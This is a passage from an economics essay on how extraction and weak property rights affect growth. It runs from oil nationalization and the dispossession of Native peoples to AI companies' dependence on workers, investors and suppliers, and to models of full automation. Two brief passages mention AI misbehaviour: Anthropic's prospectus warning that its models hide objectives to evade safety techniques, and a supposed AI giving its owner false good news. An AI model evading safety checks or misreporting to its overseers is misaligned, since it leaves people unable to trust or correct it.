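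*Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, 2011) found that between 1960 and 2006, governments were more likely to seize oil companies when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak. The pattern also held within individual countries over time. Suppose a foreign company's future taxes and expertise are worth 100 to a government, and seizing the company's oil field is worth 80. The government leaves the company alone. If a temporary jump in the oil price raises the value of seizing the field to 130, the government seizes it, even though the field will produce less oil in later years.

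A tax that rose automatically with the oil price could leave both the company and the government better off. But as the three economists explain in a summary for VoxEU, an economics website, the government is both a party to the contract and its enforcer. The company's only protections are the government's interest in future production and any checks on the people in power.

Companies can strengthen that interest by investing slowly, so that the government always has more to gain by waiting. Toews and Troya-Martinez (2022), in *Investing, Producing and Paying Taxes Under Weak Property Rights*, found that the largest Western oil companies took about two years longer to extract two-thirds of a field's output in countries with weak limits on the executive. They estimate that the delay costs such a country about $120 million a year on average.

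In the early 1960s, companies did not delay their projects in countries with weak institutions. Toews and Troya-Martinez attribute this to the threat that the United States, Britain or France would respond to a seizure with force. After about 1968, when that threat had faded and seizures became more common, companies began to delay projects in these countries but not in those with strong institutions. So the threat of foreign force had given investors much the same security as good courts would have, without protecting anyone else in the country.

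The oil evidence is limited in what it can show about rights in general, because rulers who want oil have to reassure only a handful of companies, and they can do that while robbing or neglecting everyone else. American companies, for example, invested heavily in Equatorial Guinea under Obiang.

### When settlers wanted the land without its people

The neo-Europes were sparsely populated in 1500, but they weren't empty. Open land helped settlers resist harsh governors, but it was open because colonists had driven away or killed many of its inhabitants, or because European diseases had killed them. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that the original inhabitants of places such as North America and New Zealand did not themselves become rich.

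Being productive didn't necessarily protect native people. By the late 1820s the Cherokee, whose territory included much of northern Georgia, had farms, a written constitution and a newspaper in their own script. Some owned plantations worked by enslaved people. They were investing much as the theory of inclusive institutions would predict, but white Georgians wanted their land. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. Georgia gave the land away to its own citizens by lottery anyway. In 1838 the army began forcing about 16,000 Cherokee to move west, and 4,000 of them died, by a common estimate.

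Europeans had treated native people differently when they needed their work. In the eighteenth century the Hudson's Bay Company, an English trading firm, relied on native trappers for its furs. Ann Carlos and Frank Lewis, in *Commerce by a Frozen Sea* (2010), describe how the company paid more where French traders competed with it, since trappers there could sell their furs elsewhere. Farmers who wanted the trappers' land did not need their work, so they had no such reason to keep them content.

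Justin Farrell and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Effects of Land Dispossession and Forced Migration on Indigenous Peoples in North America* that Native nations in what is now the United States lost almost 99 percent of their land. About 42 percent of the tribes in the historical records they used have no recognized land today.

In *The Slaughter of the Bison and Reversal of Fortunes on the Great Plains*, Donna Feir, Rob Gillezeau and Maggie Jones (2024) studied the destruction of the bison herds that many Native nations lived on. The peoples who relied on bison had been among the tallest in the world, which is a sign of good nutrition. Hunters killed nearly all the remaining bison in little more than a decade in the late nineteenth century, and the generations born afterward lost their entire height advantage. Income per head in these nations is still about 25 percent lower than in Native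 nations that never relied on bison.

The settlers' inclusive institutions depended partly on this dispossession. Under the Homestead Act of 1862, a family could claim 160 acres of public land by living on it and farming it for five years. Much of that land had recently belonged to Native nations, which had lost it through force or pressure. The broad ownership that economists credit for American growth therefore came partly from the government distributing land it had taken. Acemoglu accepts that the norms and ideology of powerful people are central to his account of colonialism, because they determined how harshly those people could treat each group.

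### The Banda Islands and South Africa

The Banda islanders' skill at growing nutmeg didn't save them, because the Dutch could replace them. In 1621 Jan Pieterszoon Coen, the governor-general of the Dutch East India Company, killed, enslaved or drove out nearly all the roughly 15,000 people there. According to *Why Nations Fail*, he then divided the land into 68 plantations and gave them to Dutchmen. The company sold them enslaved workers, and a few surviving islanders taught the planters how to grow the spices.

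Acemoglu and Robinson also recount that the rulers of Banten, on Java, cut down their pepper vines in the hope that the Dutch would leave them alone. In 1686 a visitor to Maguindanao, in the southern Philippines, heard that a former ruler had destroyed the nutmeg and clove trees there for the same reason. The massacre gave the company its monopoly, but fear of similar treatment led others to destroy productive trees and vines. An estimate of how conquest affected output would have to include those losses.

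In South Africa, by contrast, white employers wanted the people who lost their land to work for them. The Natives Land Act of 1913 reserved about 7 percent of the country's land for Black people, who made up roughly two-thirds of the population, and stopped them from buying or renting land in most other areas. *Why Nations Fail* reports that Black miners' real wages fell by 30 percent between 1911 and 1921. In 1961, after decades of fairly steady economic growth, those wages were still 12 percent below their 1911 level.

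But employers' need for Black workers gave those workers some power. By the 1970s, South African factories were short of skilled labor, because the state had reserved many skilled jobs for whites and spent little on Black schools. Black workers in Durban held large strikes in 1973, and in 1979 the government began to recognize Black trade unions. These unions later helped end apartheid, though foreign sanctions and a weak economy also put pressure on the government. The Cherokee could not have won anything by refusing to work, because Georgia's settlers wanted their land and did not depend on their labor.

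### What do growth figures leave out?

Output per head counts only the people present when it is measured. Suppose 100 people in a valley produce 10 each. Settlers drive them out, and 100 newcomers produce 50 each. Output per head is now five times as high, and the figure leaves out the people who lost their homes or lives. Even if two of the original inhabitants remain among 98 settlers and have no income, average output is still 49.

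Measures of institutions can miss the same people. The nineteenth-century United States scores near the top for constraints on the executive, although these constraints did little for the Cherokee or enslaved people. In cross-country regressions, neo-Europes such as Australia count as successes for secure property, and they are successes for most of their present inhabitants. But Australia's official statistics still put the life expectancy of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people more than eight years below that of other Australians.

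It's much harder to say whether dispossession made these countries grow faster. Cheap land attracted settlers, kept their wages high and gave many of them a farm. Settlers could instead have bought or rented land at prices its owners freely accepted, and Native farmers could have used the new crops and markets themselves. This would probably have slowed settlement, but it might not have reduced output per head. All four neo-Europes dispossessed their native peoples, so comparing them can't show how they would have grown otherwise.

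High growth has therefore coexisted with the removal of people the growing economy didn't need. The evidence on growth is a good argument for protecting people whose work, money or ideas are needed for production. It can't show that protecting everyone else helps the economy, so their rights must be justified and enforced in some other way.

In Botswana, the government began moving San hunter-gatherers out of the Central Kalahari Game Reserve in 1997. The diamond industry didn't need their labor, and they were a small minority of voters. The San went to court, and in 2006 the High Court ruled that the government had wrongfully deprived them of their land. The government applied the ruling narrowly but let some of them go home, whereas Georgia had ignored the US Supreme Court in 1832.

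## How far does AI production still depend on willing workers and investors?

At the end of 2026, the companies that build AI still need the cooperation of many people, including engineers, shareholders, chipmakers and paying customers, whereas Botswana's diamond mines could operate without the San. The companies' need for human labor is shrinking fast, but several need outside money more than they did a year ago.

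### How much paid work can AI do?

The Remote Labor Index, which AI researchers introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would find the result at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met this standard on 2.5 percent of projects in 2025. In November 2026 the figure for Claude Fable 5.2 was 41.3 percent, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The three other models with scores in the same table reached 18 to 21 percent.

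A customer can save money with an agent that fails more often than it succeeds. Suppose a freelancer charges $600 for a project, while an agent costs $20, checking its work costs $60, and it fails 58.7 percent of the time. A customer who always tries the agent first, and hires the freelancer when it fails, pays $80 plus 58.7 percent of $600, or about $432 on average. Freelancers lose about 41 percent of their projects, but customers still need them for the other 59 percent.

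The index covers only work that a person can do alone at a computer. Physical work is further from automation, though the models are improving at it too. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent on RoboDojo Sim, a test of controlling simulated robots, while the other models in Anthropic's table scored between 28 and 39 percent. A simulated robot doesn't have to cope with worn parts or a patient who moves unexpectedly, so this is weak evidence about hospitals and building sites. The consultancy McKinsey expects American jobs to grow most in healthcare, construction and management over the next decade. Its report *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 6 to 16 million workers in shrinking occupations, mostly office support, retail and transport, may have to find a different kind of job.

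### Do employers already need fewer people?

The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) attributes this estimate to a report by two research groups, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The two groups attribute the gap to employers not hiring people in the first place, and say AI may be one cause. They also point to higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom, either of which could have reduced hiring even without AI.

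*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that employment just after college fell by 5 percentage points among graduates whose subjects were most exposed to AI. Their earnings fell by 13 percent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries.

In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people asked Claude to do, and found no detectable effect on employment. Real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7 percent lower in the occupations that used AI most, and the lowest-paid workers lost the most. Both results could be right, because an occupation's total employment changes slowly and a hiring freeze affects newcomers long before it shows up in the total.

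Workers still receive more than half of the value of what American businesses produce. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put their share of nonfarm business output at 53.8 percent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. But the share has been falling since about 2000, so AI can't explain most of the decline. The share is also an imperfect measure of how much employers need their workers, because an irreplaceable worker may still be badly paid.

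Workers can lose bargaining power well before employers can do without them. Gene Sperling, who advised three presidents on economic policy, argues that workers can demand better conditions in a tight job market because they have other offers. If fewer companies are hiring, refusing a bad offer is riskier.

### Can the laboratories do without their researchers?

AI companies have gone further than most in automating their own work. Anthropic wrote in the prospectus it had to publish before selling shares to the public that its models produce "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its research, including safety research, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the core of the business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to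 lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this.

A company can be sued for misleading statements in a prospectus, so a prospectus is better evidence than a press release. But lawyers encourage companies to list every conceivable risk, so the warnings don't show how likely Anthropic thinks each risk is.

Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that misbehaving models could undermine its research or introduce weaknesses into later models. The company therefore still needs people to choose the experiments and decide whether to trust the results. If the staff who can do this left, it could probably keep producing code for a while, but it would understand less about what the code did.

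Staff who are hard to replace have used this power before. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days the board had agreed to take him back. Anthropic's staff also have some formal power. Mowshowitz reports that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company.

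AI companies' staff are also expensive. Krishna Rao, who joined Anthropic as chief financial officer in 2024, held shares and options worth up to $741 million before taxes and the cost of exercising the options, according to *Anthropic sets a $1.4 trillion IPO target* (Estrada, 2026). *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* (Dina, 2026) reports that employees could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day of trading. A researcher with several million dollars can afford to quit, so success may make staff harder to keep even as the models take over more of their work.

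AI companies may already spend more on computing than on people. Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion on computing for research and development in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom* (Garfinkle, 2026).

### Who pays for the data centers?

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, mostly on data centers and the chips inside them. That was 84 percent more than a year earlier. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) puts their planned spending for the whole year at $720 billion to $740 billion, and expects about a trillion dollars in 2027.

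Until recently these companies could easily pay for such investment from their own earnings. The four companies' combined free cash flow, which is the cash from their operations minus capital spending, fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the following year. In the third quarter of 2026 it was about −$25 billion, according to CFi.CN's *AI基建狂飙推高资本开支 自由现金流承压但收入增速亮眼* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. Only Microsoft still covered its capital spending from its operations. Together, the companies' operations still paid for nearly nine-tenths of the roughly $210 billion they invested that quarter.

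The companies can cover part of the shortfall from savings. Meta, for example, has more than $82 billion in cash and securities. But they are also turning to outsiders:

- **Debt.** Bank of America counted $121 billion of American bonds that the four companies and Oracle, another cloud company, issued in 2025. Their average for 2020 to 2024 was $28 billion a year.
- **Shares.** Google announced plans in mid-2026 to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).
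- **Partners.** Meta is paying only a fifth of the $41 billion cost of data centers in Louisiana and Texas. Other owners are to provide the remaining $33 billion or so and lease the buildings to Meta.
- **State funds.** Singapore's GIC jointly led a $30 billion investment in Anthropic in February 2026, and funds belonging to Abu Dhabi and Qatar also hold stakes in the company.

Investors' doubts can make it more expensive for a company to raise money. Meta's share price fell 7 percent the day after it reported its third-quarter results, and Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, attributes the fall to worry about its spending. At a lower price, Meta would have to sell more of the company to raise the same amount. But it is creating a class of shares that can raise money without weakening the control of its founder, Mark Zuckerberg.

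### What did Anthropic's share sale show?

Anthropic depends on outside money much more than the cloud companies do. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, while investors and lenders provided $110.8 billion, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. In November it raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering, the largest ever. The previous record was the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

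Anthropic was in no danger of running out of money. At the end of June it had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, almost everything it had ever raised. It wanted more because it had committed to buying computing worth an estimated $475 billion to about $800 billion, depending mainly on whether chip leases are included. The June reserves, the share sale and a further $26 billion from a private sale add up to about $239 billion, or 30 percent of the highest estimate. This total slightly overstates the company's funds because existing shareholders were selling some of the shares, about 3 percent under the opening terms announced in Anthropic (2026).

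The rest will have to come from later investors or from customers. About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay for its models by usage. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that many of these businesses can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, while Anthropic owes much of the money for computing regardless. It has been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts.

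Anthropic's sales are covering more of its costs. It spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. If that trend continues, the company could eventually pay for its own growth. It can't do so yet, since it made its first quarterly operating profit in the spring of 2026 and then a loss in the third quarter.

Anthropic's share sale is good evidence that AI companies need willing investors, but it also shows that investors will pay a great deal without getting much control. At least 100 venture capital firms own part of the company, but none appears to hold more than 5 percent, according to Garfinkle. *Anthropic IPO set to price at the top of its range* (Dina 2026) reports that Amazon and Google together stand to own over a quarter. However, the founders hold a special share that Mowshowitz expects will let them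 largely run the company indefinitely. Shareholders can sell their shares to someone else but can't ask for their money back, so they have to rely on the law and on the company's wish to raise money again.

### Which suppliers could refuse?

Even a company with unlimited money couldn't simply build its own supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. It prints their finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell these machines to China. China's AI models have still stayed close behind the American ones, so a refusal to supply equipment can hinder a country's AI development without stopping it.

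Shortages have a similar effect to refusals. Intel couldn't meet demand in the third quarter of 2026 because it lacked memory, chip packaging and other components, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Capital Spending Outruns Cash Flow as Intel Faces Supply Limits* (2026). Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late.

Anthropic rents most of its computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also sell competing AI. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that these suppliers might "prioritize their own compute needs" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). To reduce this risk, it has spent years on software that lets it move work between four kinds of chips. It has also agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceX through 2029.

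Suppliers face the hold-up problem too. Once a cloud company has built a data center for a large customer, the customer could demand a lower price. Contracts that require the customer to pay even for capacity it doesn't use reduce this risk. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes the three cloud companies at least $276.2 billion on such terms.

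Some of Anthropic's suppliers also own part of it. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, an affiliate of TSMC and three other chip companies bought non-voting shares in the $26 billion private sale. A chipmaker that owns part of Anthropic has less reason to stop supplying it. But some of this money will return to the same companies as payment for chips and computing, so the private sale is weaker evidence of independent investors' confidence than the public sale.

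Anthropic now plans to have its own data centers, leased from partners who find the land and power and run the buildings. The rent comes to $125.2 billion over five years. This would make Anthropic less dependent on its rivals, but someone still has to persuade landowners, power companies and local governments to cooperate.

Local governments sometimes refuse to support data centers. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of a large proposed data center. Annexation would have given the project city water. The developer then pursued the project outside the city with a cooling system that used less water. Data Center Watch, a group that tracks local opposition, counted $64 billion of American projects that opponents had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. A town can make a data center slower or more expensive to build,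 but it has much less power than ASML because the developer can usually build elsewhere.

### Do data centers go where the law protects them?

Data centers can go almost anywhere with power and a good network connection, so the law might influence their location even more than it influences where oil companies drill. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that the United States accounted for 45 percent of data centers' electricity use worldwide in 2024, China for 25 percent and Europe for 15 percent.

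These figures are only weak evidence that companies want strong courts, because other factors also favor the United States. It has the largest cloud companies, cheap gas and many customers, and its restrictions on exporting the best chips keep some data centers from going abroad. China's large share shows that a country can build many data centers without independent courts, at least when most of the investors are its own companies.

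The Gulf monarchies are a better test because they want foreign companies to build there. In May 2025 OpenAI and several partners announced a data center in Abu Dhabi that would use 1 gigawatt of power, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. Abu Dhabi already had a financial district, the Abu Dhabi Global Market, that applies English common law in its own courts, with judges from Britain and other common-law countries. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft law that would let foreign states' laws apply to data in certain data centers on its territory.

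These arrangements suggest that investors care about legal protection and that a monarchy can give it to them without giving it to everyone else. The Gulf states also have cheap energy and large state funds, so it's hard to say how much the guarantees matter.

Investors also face some risks at home, even with strong courts. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then labeled the company a supply chain risk. In August a district court largely sided with Anthropic, but in September a divided appeals court upheld the label, and the company has asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic's prospectus lists nationalization among the risks to investors.

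The table gives a rough judgment of how much the leading AI companies depend on each group.

| Who could refuse | Dependence at the end of 2026 | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Workers in general | Strong, especially for physical work | Weakening, fastest in office work |
| Researchers and engineers | Strong for choosing and checking work, weaker for writing code | Weakening |
| Investors and lenders | Very strong for Anthropic, moderate for the cloud companies | Growing for the cloud companies, uncertain for Anthropic |
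| Customers | Strong, since many can leave at short notice | Little change |
| Makers of chips and lithography machines | Very strong, with few or no substitutes | Little change |
| Landowners, power companies and towns | Strong as a group, weak for any single town | Probably growing as projects get larger |
| Courts and host governments | Moderate, since special guarantees can replace general legal protection | Uncertain |

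## Would extraction still slow growth under full automation?

Under full automation, machines can do all the work of production, so output no longer needs human labor. Workers, the largest group that can refuse to cooperate with the owners of AI, would lose that leverage. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel use a slightly looser definition: every good or service has a machine-made version that buyers find a close enough substitute, and machines are plentiful. People could still work, perhaps for high wages, but production wouldn't depend on it.

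### How the ruler's best share changes

In the earlier model of a tax-collecting ruler, a measures how much production depends on inputs that people supply willingly. The ruler collects the most revenue by taking a share 1 − a of output, which reduces output to a^(a/(1−a)) times its untaxed level. The table sets untaxed output to 100.

| a | Ruler's best share | Output | Ruler's take | Left for everyone else |
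|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.2 | 80% | 67 | 53 | 13 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 85 | 81 | 4 |

As a falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the loss of output shrinks from half to about 15 percent, while the amount left for everyone else falls from 25 to 4.

Taking too much also hurts the ruler less as a falls. If a is 0.5 and he takes 99 percent, output drops to 1, leaving him almost nothing to collect. If a is 0.05, output after the same seizure is still 78, and he collects nearly all of it. He would gain little from limiting his own power the way King William did when he needed Parliament's money.

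Replacing workers with machines doesn't by itself bring a to zero, however, because people can also withhold capital. A company with no employees might still depend on its bondholders.

### What would drive growth?

In standard growth theory, each extra machine adds less output than the last because there are only so many people to use them. Saving more therefore makes a country richer but doesn't permanently raise its growth rate. If machines could build and run other machines, this limit would disappear. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews the theory and concludes that fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate, while automating research alone might not.

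Workers could keep their wages but become much less important to the economy. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy where computers can do all the work that growth depends on. Output eventually rises in proportion to computing power and labor, wages settle at the cost of the computing that could replace the worker, and labor's share of income falls toward zero. Suppose workers and machines each earn 50 today, wages stay the same, and machine income grows by 19 percent a year. After 20 years, machines earn about 1,620, and the workers' share has fallen from half to 3 percent. A general strike would then reduce output by about 3 percent.

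*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) also predicts that workers will become much poorer relative to the owners of capital. Mass unemployment is less certain, because some people may be willing to work for any wage.

In the simplest model of such an economy, called AK, yearly output is Y = AK, where K is the stock of machines and A is what each unit of machines produces in a year. If the owners reinvest a share s of output and a fraction d of the machines wears out each year, the stock grows at the rate sA − d.

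As an illustration, not a forecast, suppose A = 0.30, d = 0.05 and s = 0.8. Growth is then 0.8 × 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.19, or 19 percent a year. Growth is the same whether the machines belong to a million shareholders or to one family, as long as the owners reinvest the same share.

Now suppose outsiders own 60 percent of the machines and reinvest only 0.2 of their output because they fear that a ruler will seize the machines. The average share reinvested falls to 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44, and growth falls to 8.2 percent. If the ruler then seizes everything at once and reinvests 0.8 of output, growth returns to 19 percent. A believable promise never to seize anything would also restore 19 percent, so the ruler has no reason based on growth to prefer one over the other.

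Growth would partly recover even if the ruler did nothing. The insiders' stock of machines keeps growing at 19 percent a year and the outsiders' at 1 percent, so the outsiders' share of the machines shrinks. After ten years it is about 23 percent, and total growth is back to about 15 percent. But by then the economy is about half as large as it would have been without the fear, and it never catches up.

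Growth also depends heavily on whether the new owner spends the money as Mobutu did. If the ruler reinvests only 40 percent of output after the seizure, growth is 7 percent, lower than when the outsiders feared seizure.

In this simplified example, nobody resists the seizure or sabotages a machine. Land, energy and minerals never run short, though in reality they would eventually limit the number of machines. The example also holds A fixed, although new technology would raise it and bad decisions could lower it.

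*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) presents a model in which machines improve as data accumulates. In the model, more data or more machines alone can produce only limited growth, but together they make output rise without limit in a finite time. No real economy could do that, but if data and machines reinforce each other this strongly, losing a source of useful data could slow growth much more than the AK example suggests. Customers and rival firms might be such a source, and they could refuse to share what they know.

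### When could the machines pay for themselves?

*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) examines when automation could continue without any savings from workers, a point it calls "automation breakaway".

Suppose an economy produces 100 and has to invest 30 a year to keep automating. Workers earn 60 and save a tenth of it, or 6. The owners of machines earn 40 and save 60 percent, or 24, so automation still needs the workers' savings. If machines take over more jobs and their owners' income rises to 52, the owners save about 31 and can fund automation by themselves, even if the new machines are inefficient and total output falls to 95. Edhan and Hellman show that automation can stop depending on workers' savings even while it lowers output. They also find that an investor who expects wages to shrink may start reducing his reliance on workers'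 savings while those savings are still useful to him.

After breakaway, the owners of machines no longer depend on workers, but they still depend on each other. Trammell and Patel point out that in an economy driven by capital, a lower saving rate reduces the growth rate itself, which doesn't happen when growth comes mainly from labor-saving technology. So as long as many people own the machines, frightening them into saving less could hurt growth more than frightening investors does now.

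Investors could also leave faster. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries. When one country raises its taxes, he sends all his new investment to the other. If capital earns 5 percent a year, the low-tax country will have twice as much of his capital as the high-tax one after about a decade, but if capital earns 100 percent, this takes only a year. And factories that need no skilled workers could go almost anywhere. Countries that compete for capital would have strong reasons to treat its owners well, though this wouldn't protect people who owned nothing.

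### Which of the older reasons for restraint would remain?

Of the arguments that extraction slows growth, full automation would most weaken the one about effort. A robot's output, unlike a serf's, doesn't depend on who keeps the proceeds, and its owner needs neither threats nor rewards to get careful work from it.

The argument that extraction wastes talent would also weaken. Barbados wasted the abilities of most of its people, but if machines can do every job better, keeping people out of an occupation doesn't reduce output. It would still reduce output during the transition, when nobody knows which human skills will matter longest.

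Colonists in South Africa impoverished people to get cheap labor. Elites would also lose this motive once a machine cost less than the lowest wage.

But people could still occupy land that others want, as the Cherokee did. Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources earn about 5 percent of the world's income, so there is relatively little to gain from seizing land today. They expect the share to approach 100 percent if solar panels and robot factories ever fill the world. Ordinary landowners would then have much more to lose, and no work to offer in exchange for keeping their land.

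### Would rulers still give up growth to keep power?

Rulers can fear people whose work they don't need. *Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) formally models this fear. Workers in the model can revolt and, if they succeed, take the owners' capital. A revolt is more likely to succeed when wages are low relative to income from capital. Individual firms ignore this risk when they decide what to automate, because one firm's choice hardly affects it.

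A government that represented all the owners would take the risk of revolt into account. If limiting automation were its only tool, it would choose the level that gave workers the highest total income, even though it cared only about the owners. Extra income from capital wouldn't help the owners, because it would make revolt more tempting and lower their chance of keeping what they have by the same proportion. Output would be lower than in a free market.

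Rulers may have made such choices long ago. The three economists repeat a story in which the Roman emperor Vespasian rewarded an engineer for inventing a cheap way to move heavy columns but refused to use it, because he wanted the poor to be able to earn their food.

In the full model the government has two other options. It can tax income and spend the money on public services, which people would lose by joining a revolt, or it can pay for repression. Repression costs a fixed share of output, while buying people off becomes more expensive as automation reduces workers' share of income. So repression becomes more attractive to the government as capital accumulates, and the government eventually chooses it unless the threat of revolt is quite weak or repression is very expensive. This doesn't change when firms can also invent new tasks for people.

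The next table shows long-run growth near full automation if no revolt succeeds. φ is the share of their income that owners pass on as capital, δ is depreciation, and R is the share of output that repression uses up. The examples use φ = 0.4 and δ = 0.1, two of the paper's illustrative values.

| Policy | Growth rate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Free market | φ − δ | 30% |
| Redistribution | φ/2 − δ | 10% |
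| Repression costing 20% of output | φ(1 − R) − δ | 22% |
| Repression costing 65% of output | φ(1 − R) − δ | 4% |

Repression allows faster growth than redistribution if repression costs less than half of output. Even heavily policed states have spent much less than that on their security forces, and AI surveillance might make repression cheaper still.

But the government sometimes chooses repression even when it leads to slower growth. In one of the paper's examples, the economy has almost stopped needing workers, and the government switches to repression even though it costs 65 percent of output. It accepts long-run growth of 4 percent instead of 10 because it is a political loser without repression, which raises its chance of surviving each period from about 62 percent to 95 percent.

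The ranking of the policies depends partly on the model's assumption that people consume everything the government gives them. This is why redistribution slows growth so much in the model. If people received shares in the machines and reinvested the income, growth might not fall at all. The model also assumes that repression does not harm invention, so it probably makes repression look better for growth than it would be.

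Democracy isn't safe in this model either, because owners can pay to overthrow an elected government and set up a repressive one. If repression costs 20 percent of output and leaves a 5 percent chance of a successful revolt, they will eventually overthrow any democracy that taxes them at more than 24 percent. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the owners can coordinate a coup, which may be difficult for rival companies.

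### Would many owners find what one would miss?

A classic argument for private ownership is that no planner can gather all the knowledge scattered across an economy. AI weakens this argument. Trammell and Patel note that a state could own all the capital and still let AI entrepreneurs compete, each responding to prices and conditions in its own line of business. They also think large investors will keep earning higher returns than small ones, in which case concentrated ownership would be more efficient.

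Competing AI systems may not be independent, though. Suppose a strange but valuable idea has a 10 percent chance of appealing to any one investor. If ten investors judge it separately, there's a 65 percent chance that at least one will back it. Ten copies of the same model, all trained to serve the same owner, might make the same judgment, in which case the chance would stay near 10 percent.

A sensible owner could solve much of this problem by training different models, or by funding some rejected ideas at random. But he would have no reason to support an idea that might remove him from power, such as a cheap way for other people to build their own machines.

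Errors that nobody dares to report are a related problem. An AI system might learn to give its owner false good news if he rewarded good news, even though, unlike a Chinese academic or official, it had no career to protect.

A rival's better results would expose many such errors. A sole owner would have no rival to compare himself with, so he could believe for years that his factories were more productive than they were. Physical tests would catch some mistakes, since a power plant either produces electricity or doesn't. Mistakes about which technologies were worth developing would be harder to catch.

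There is hardly any direct evidence on how much extraction would slow growth under full automation. The Soviet Union is the nearest precedent for an economy with a single owner, but we can learn little from it about AI. Its planners had far too much to calculate, and they relied on reports from managers who had reasons to lie. AI could do the calculations, but it would help with the dishonest reporting only if its own reports were honest.

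I think blocked ideas and hidden errors are the strongest remaining reasons to expect extraction to slow growth under full automation. But they are arguments against a single owner who can't be challenged. A handful of rival owners could avoid much of the harm without giving anyone else any rights.

### Would anyone else share in the growth?

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that most people could end up with very little even if output soared. They say governments and companies invest in people because people bring in taxes and profits or can threaten those in power. Income from AI would remove the financial reason to invest in them, much as oil income does. Parents might still prefer human teachers, but the government would get no return from paying for schools. And since AI doesn't run out as oil does, rulers would never have to prepare for a future without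 it.

This is mainly a prediction about who benefits from growth, so a fast-growing economy wouldn't refute it. Resource-rich countries give it some support, but they also show that rulers with similar incomes can behave very differently. Drago and Laine compare Equatorial Guinea with Oman, another autocracy with resource rents of a little over $8,000 per person a year. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

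The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom they cite, explain such differences by threats of revolt, which can persuade a ruler to spend money on his people. Drago and Laine doubt such threats would work against a government with AI surveillance and cheap armed drones. Eibl and Hertog's explanation also does not fit easily with *Automation and Repression*, where a stronger threat leads to repression. Oman used both repression and spending in the 1970s, when it fought rebels in its southern province of Dhofar, with British and Iranian help, and built roads and clinics there.

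One good reply to Drago and Laine is that a resource curse needs rents. An oil field earns them because good fields are scarce. If several companies sell similar AI models, competition will push the price toward the cost of running them, and customers will get much of the benefit. The rents might then go to whoever owns the scarcest chips or power plants, or there might be few rents to fight over. Another reply is that Norway has oil and avoided the curse, though Drago and Laine agree that its earlier democratic institutions were crucial.

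Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about redistribution while democracy lasts. Today, high taxes can discourage people from working and starting businesses. If people no longer needed incentives to do these things, a government could redistribute more without this drawback.

Extraction would still slow growth. Suppose the government in the AK example takes a quarter of output and gives it to people who spend it all, while the owners reinvest 80 percent of what remains. Annual growth falls from 19 to 13 percent. After 20 years the economy is about 12 times its original size instead of about 32 times. The recipients are still far better off, because they get a quarter of the smaller economy's output and would otherwise get nothing.

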